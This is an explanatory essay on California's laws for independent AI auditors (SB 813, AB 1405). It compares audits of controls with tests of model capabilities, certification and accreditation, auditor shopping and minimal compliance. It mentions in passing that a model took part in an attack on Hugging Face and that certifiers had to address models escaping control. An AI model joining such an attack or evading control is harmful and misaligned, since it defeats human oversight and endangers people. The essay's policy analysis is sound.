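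| | IVO (SB 813) | Registered auditor (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| How to qualify | The agency judges expertise and independence | The auditor supplies information and pays an annual fee |
| Payment by the company under assessment | Allowed at market rates, but must not depend on the result | Reasonable compensation allowed |
| Conflicts of interest | Must manage them, and must not depend on the company for its operations or management | Must not audit its own work, or any company where an interest would impair its objectivity |
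| Regular reports | Yearly to the agency and Legislature, on methods and relevant changes in governance or funding | To the audited company, after each audit |
| Loss of status | The agency can suspend or end the designation | The agency can remove the auditor, after notice and a chance to contest |

These dates are the latest the laws allow. On 18 September, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which instructs agencies to put both laws into effect sooner.

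AB 1405 restricts movement between auditors and developers. Someone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids this only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

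Neither law settles how to treat non-cash help from the company under assessment. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR also used a model for the analysis from the same family as one that took part in the attack. SB 813 forbids "operational" dependence on the company under assessment, and the agency will have to decide whether this covers an investigation that the auditor could not have afforded without the company's credits.

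AB 1405 also contains something close to a validity requirement. Auditors must describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods, though they can redact trade secrets from this description. An auditor that makes no such claims seems to have nothing to justify. The audit report must list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This would be very useful to a buyer, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited.

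### Auditing controls instead of capabilities

Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which lists the bill's successive versions, shows that until late August, days before the final votes, a covered audit assessed whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a version that also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the final law includes neither kind of assessment.

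The change matters because a company can have good controls and a dangerous model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model's hacking ability before release. An auditor could confirm that the tests took place and that the right managers saw the results and signed the release. The developer would have kept its promise, but if it used a weak harness and stopped after a few attempts, its low scores would be poor evidence that the model cannot hack.

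An IVO can still test models directly, since California designates it based on its expertise in assessing their risks. But SB 813 sets no standard that a model has to meet, so IVOs will produce evaluations or audits more often than certificates.

### Certifying a management system, a product or a certifier

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its work on AI. The organisation needs a policy, people with clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on others, internal audits, and a procedure for correcting problems. A certifier checks that all this exists and that staff follow it.

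Suppose a company sells a system that finds deadlines in contracts, with a target of finding 60% of them. The company tests every release, records that the latest version finds 62%, tells customers about the weakness and reviews progress each quarter. It could well earn the certificate. A rival's system finds 97%, but the rival would fail certification because it keeps no records and has nobody responsible for risk. A law firm that chose between them based on the certificate would buy the system that misses 38% of deadlines.

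ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set objectives and measure its progress, but it sets no minimum level of performance for the company's products. The certificate may still be indirect evidence of quality, because a company that records its errors is more likely to fix them and to notice when a new version is much worse.

To certify the product, someone has to test it against a standard for that kind of product. ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for the bodies that do this. For example, the people who evaluate a product must not also decide whether to certify it. In the contract example, a certifier might collect 500 deadlines that neither company had seen and require a system to find 95% of them. The first system would clearly fail, while the rival would pass with 97%. That score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the rival's true rate is probably above 95% on contracts like those in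 the test.

The certificate would cover only the version the certifier tested. This is manageable for a kettle, whose design may stay the same for years. The contract system might change every month, through a new model or simply a new prompt, and each change could alter its accuracy. The certifier would have to retest it each time or say which changes are too small to matter.

Accreditation is a judgement on the certifier. An accreditation body, which has its own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, checks whether the certifier has competent staff, sound methods and protection against pressure from clients. It doesn't test the contract system. The American Council on Education does something similar when it reviews CLEP exams but not the students who take them. California's designation of IVOs is closest to accreditation.

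Accreditors face the same choice as certifiers, between certifying the process and examining the result. SB 813's criteria mostly concern process, such as an applicant's qualifications, methods and independence. They do not cover how often the applicant finds a serious fault when one exists. Accredited laboratories often have to show this through proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends every laboratory the same sample and compares their answers.

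California could do the same with AI systems that contain planted faults. Suppose one applicant finds 90% of serious faults in the long run and another finds 60%. If each examined systems with 20 separate faults and had to find at least 17, the better one would pass about 87% of the time and the weaker one less than 2%. Somebody would have to build the systems and keep them secret. Verifiers who are good at finding planted faults may be worse at finding unplanned ones, but the results would still give the state more information than an application form.

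### An audit's weight in court

In March 2025, SB 813's sponsors replaced the bill's original, unrelated text with a plan for private organisations to certify AI models. Over the next year, the Legislature repeatedly reduced the value of a certificate.

Suppose a certified model sends a warehouse robot the wrong instruction and an injured worker sues the developer. Under the March 2025 version of the bill, certification was an affirmative defence, so the developer could defeat the claim by proving that the model was certified at the time. By May, the certificate created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the worker could try to rebut. The January 2026 version dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can consider it along with the other evidence.

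The first version would have relied far too heavily on a certificate. Certifiers' plans had to address cyberattacks, biological weapons, malign persuasion and models that escape control, but a model could pass tests for all of these and still be bad at directing robots. In Kane's terms, the law would have used the score to justify a decision that the evidence did not support. Under the final rule, the worker's lawyer can ask what the auditor tested and whether the tests were relevant to the accident.

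SB 813 states that audits are voluntary, and a developer has less reason to pay for one that gives it little legal protection. Stronger protection will make developers want a certificate more, but it will also increase what they gain from finding an examiner who grants one easily.

### The November recommendations

On 18 November Newsom released a plan that would make outside testing compulsory. Four experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and law at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises their main proposal, under which the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing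 during training, development and deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the 85-page plan also aims to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately and not just as a formality.

Under proposals described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings. Under OpenAI's November agreements, by contrast, the company can redact evaluators' public reports.

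Turning a standard into a test is hard. Suppose the state prohibited models from giving meaningful help to someone planning a cyberattack. The IVO would have to decide which attacks to try, how skilled the imaginary attacker is and how much help counts as meaningful. That last decision sets the cut score, so a private verifier would in effect be setting the legal standard. Two verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. The College Board's panels face a similar problem when they define a C student, but their members discuss it together and produce one cut score for each exam.

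The plan also suggests a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. This seems a poor choice of tax because it would fall hardest on the companies that chose the most thorough audits. With a 10% surcharge, a company would pay an extra $20,000 on a $200,000 audit and $200,000 on a $2 million one. A levy based on a company's revenue or computing power could raise the same money without penalizing thorough audits.

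Other proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let officials order the immediate shutdown of a model that poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. None of the recommendations is binding. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

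### Rules in other places

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which would make it stricter than California's current laws. According to PolicyRisk, a new Virginia law directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in September. It also reports that nearly 30 countries support an international statement in favour of independent evaluation.

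The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model and test it against simulated attacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a July 2025 code of practice, whose signatories commit to using independent external evaluators. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

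The code exempts a developer from using external evaluators if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exemption is realistic while the field is small, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The evaluators' findings go into the developer's own case for the model's safety, so even in Europe evaluators do not issue a certificate.

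### Buyers who cannot tell good systems from imitations

The economic case for certification comes from a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay full price for a good one, and its seller may leave the market.

Suppose half of all contract-reading systems are good and worth $100,000 a year to a law firm, while the other half are imitations worth $20,000. A firm that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000. If a good system costs $70,000 a year to provide, its developer will lose money and stop selling it. Only the imitations will remain, and firms will pay $20,000 for them.

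A certificate can solve this if it is accurate. If it costs the developer $10,000 and only good systems earn it, a certified system can sell for up to $100,000, which covers the developer's $80,000 in total costs, including the certificate. But if the examiner also passes 40% of the imitations, only about 71% of certified systems are good, and a firm will pay at most about $77,000. The developer of a good system then loses money, as it would without a certificate. In this example, the examiner has to fail at least two-thirds of the imitations for good systems to stay on the market.

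This argument supports valid certificates more strongly than certificates in general. It also applies to the certifiers themselves. If law firms can't tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, they won't pay more for a system the strict one has approved, and developers will have no reason to pay its higher fees. Licensing and accreditation are meant to prevent this by keeping the worst certifiers out.

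Another reason to use licensed private verifiers, according to Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, is that they can keep up with the technology better than a legislature can. The speed of progress supports this. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 99.9% in less than six months, so a statute that named it as the official test would have been out of date almost at once. SB 813 avoids this problem by letting IVOs propose their own benchmarks. But this also lets them choose easy ones, and buyers cannot compare two systems that passed different tests.

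### Choosing a lenient examiner

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage bonds also paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch to another agency if they expected a better rating. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI auditing could repeat this mistake. The US government's inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's, one of the agencies, gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

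Shopping for a certificate can improve a developer's chance of passing even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a model is below the required standard, and three licensed verifiers would fail it 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. If the state assigned one at random, the model would pass about 27% of the time. A developer that knew which verifier was most lenient could raise this to 50% by choosing that one. If it could hire all three and publish only the best result, the chance would be 64% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), assuming the verdicts are independent.

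SB 813's ban on payment that depends on the result would not change any of these numbers, because the developer pays the same fee whatever the verdict. The pressure on verifiers comes from the prospect of future business. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would help, but a developer that could still choose its verifier would choose the lenient one. Having the state assign verifiers, as the plan suggests, would address this more directly, especially if developers also had to disclose every examination they undergo.

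AI developers have less to gain from shopping for an audit under SB 813 than bond sellers had from shopping for a rating. The law or their own rules required many investors to hold highly rated bonds, so a good rating was worth a great deal to the seller. An SB 813 audit has much less legal value. This incentive would grow if California made a licence from an IVO a condition of release.

Incentives were not the only reason the ratings failed. The agencies' models relied heavily on years when house prices had mostly risen, so the agencies underestimated how many borrowers across the country might default at once. An agency with no financial interest in the result could have made the same error of extrapolation. AI verifiers who use the same few benchmarks could likewise all be wrong about the same systems. Assigning verifiers at random would not help, because the errors would occur even if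 developers did not shop around.

### Doing the minimum

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies will test their models mainly to reassure the public. She believes strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns, however, that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum to comply, which makes it harder for the assessor to persuade them to make deeper changes.

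The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI tools used in hiring. The law seems to have defined its scope too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found published audits from only 18. The law left employers a lot of room to decide that it didn't apply to them, so an outsider could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking it.

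Without the law, there might have been no published audits at all, so the example doesn't show that legal duties make assessment worse. It does show how much depends on the way the law defines what companies must have audited. A duty to audit "internal controls" would be easy to satisfy with documents. Companies would have less room to do the minimum if they had to let a verifier chosen by the state attempt a set of attacks, and had to publish how many succeeded. Developers would still have a reason to train against the kinds of attack verifiers usually try, and a better score would be misleading if the models remained just as vulnerable to other attacks.

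A wider duty also requires more kinds of expertise. The same group's guidelines call for auditors who understand privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and who examine incentives inside the company as well as the technology. Few evaluators have all of this expertise. If a law required full audits before enough qualified people were available, the state would have to delay the requirement or license less qualified auditors.

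### Whether the science is ready

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute, now the UK AI Security Institute, in November 2023. At the time, it said the institute's evaluations would not aim to label any system "safe", because it was not clear that the available techniques could justify such a definite conclusion. The institute has since tested many models and become much better at finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but it still reports the results of particular tests and does not certify models as safe.

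The original reason for this caution still holds. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The paper also says that nobody can easily predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A certificate of general safety would have to deal with all three problems.

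Narrower certificates are more realistic. A body that certifies contract-reading systems knows what the systems are for, can collect a fair sample of contracts and can check every answer. It could later find out how many deadlines its customers missed, and correct its test if certified systems did badly. A body that certifies that a frontier model cannot cause a catastrophe would have no comparable record to learn from, since years without a catastrophe might reflect good safeguards, a lack of capable attackers or luck.
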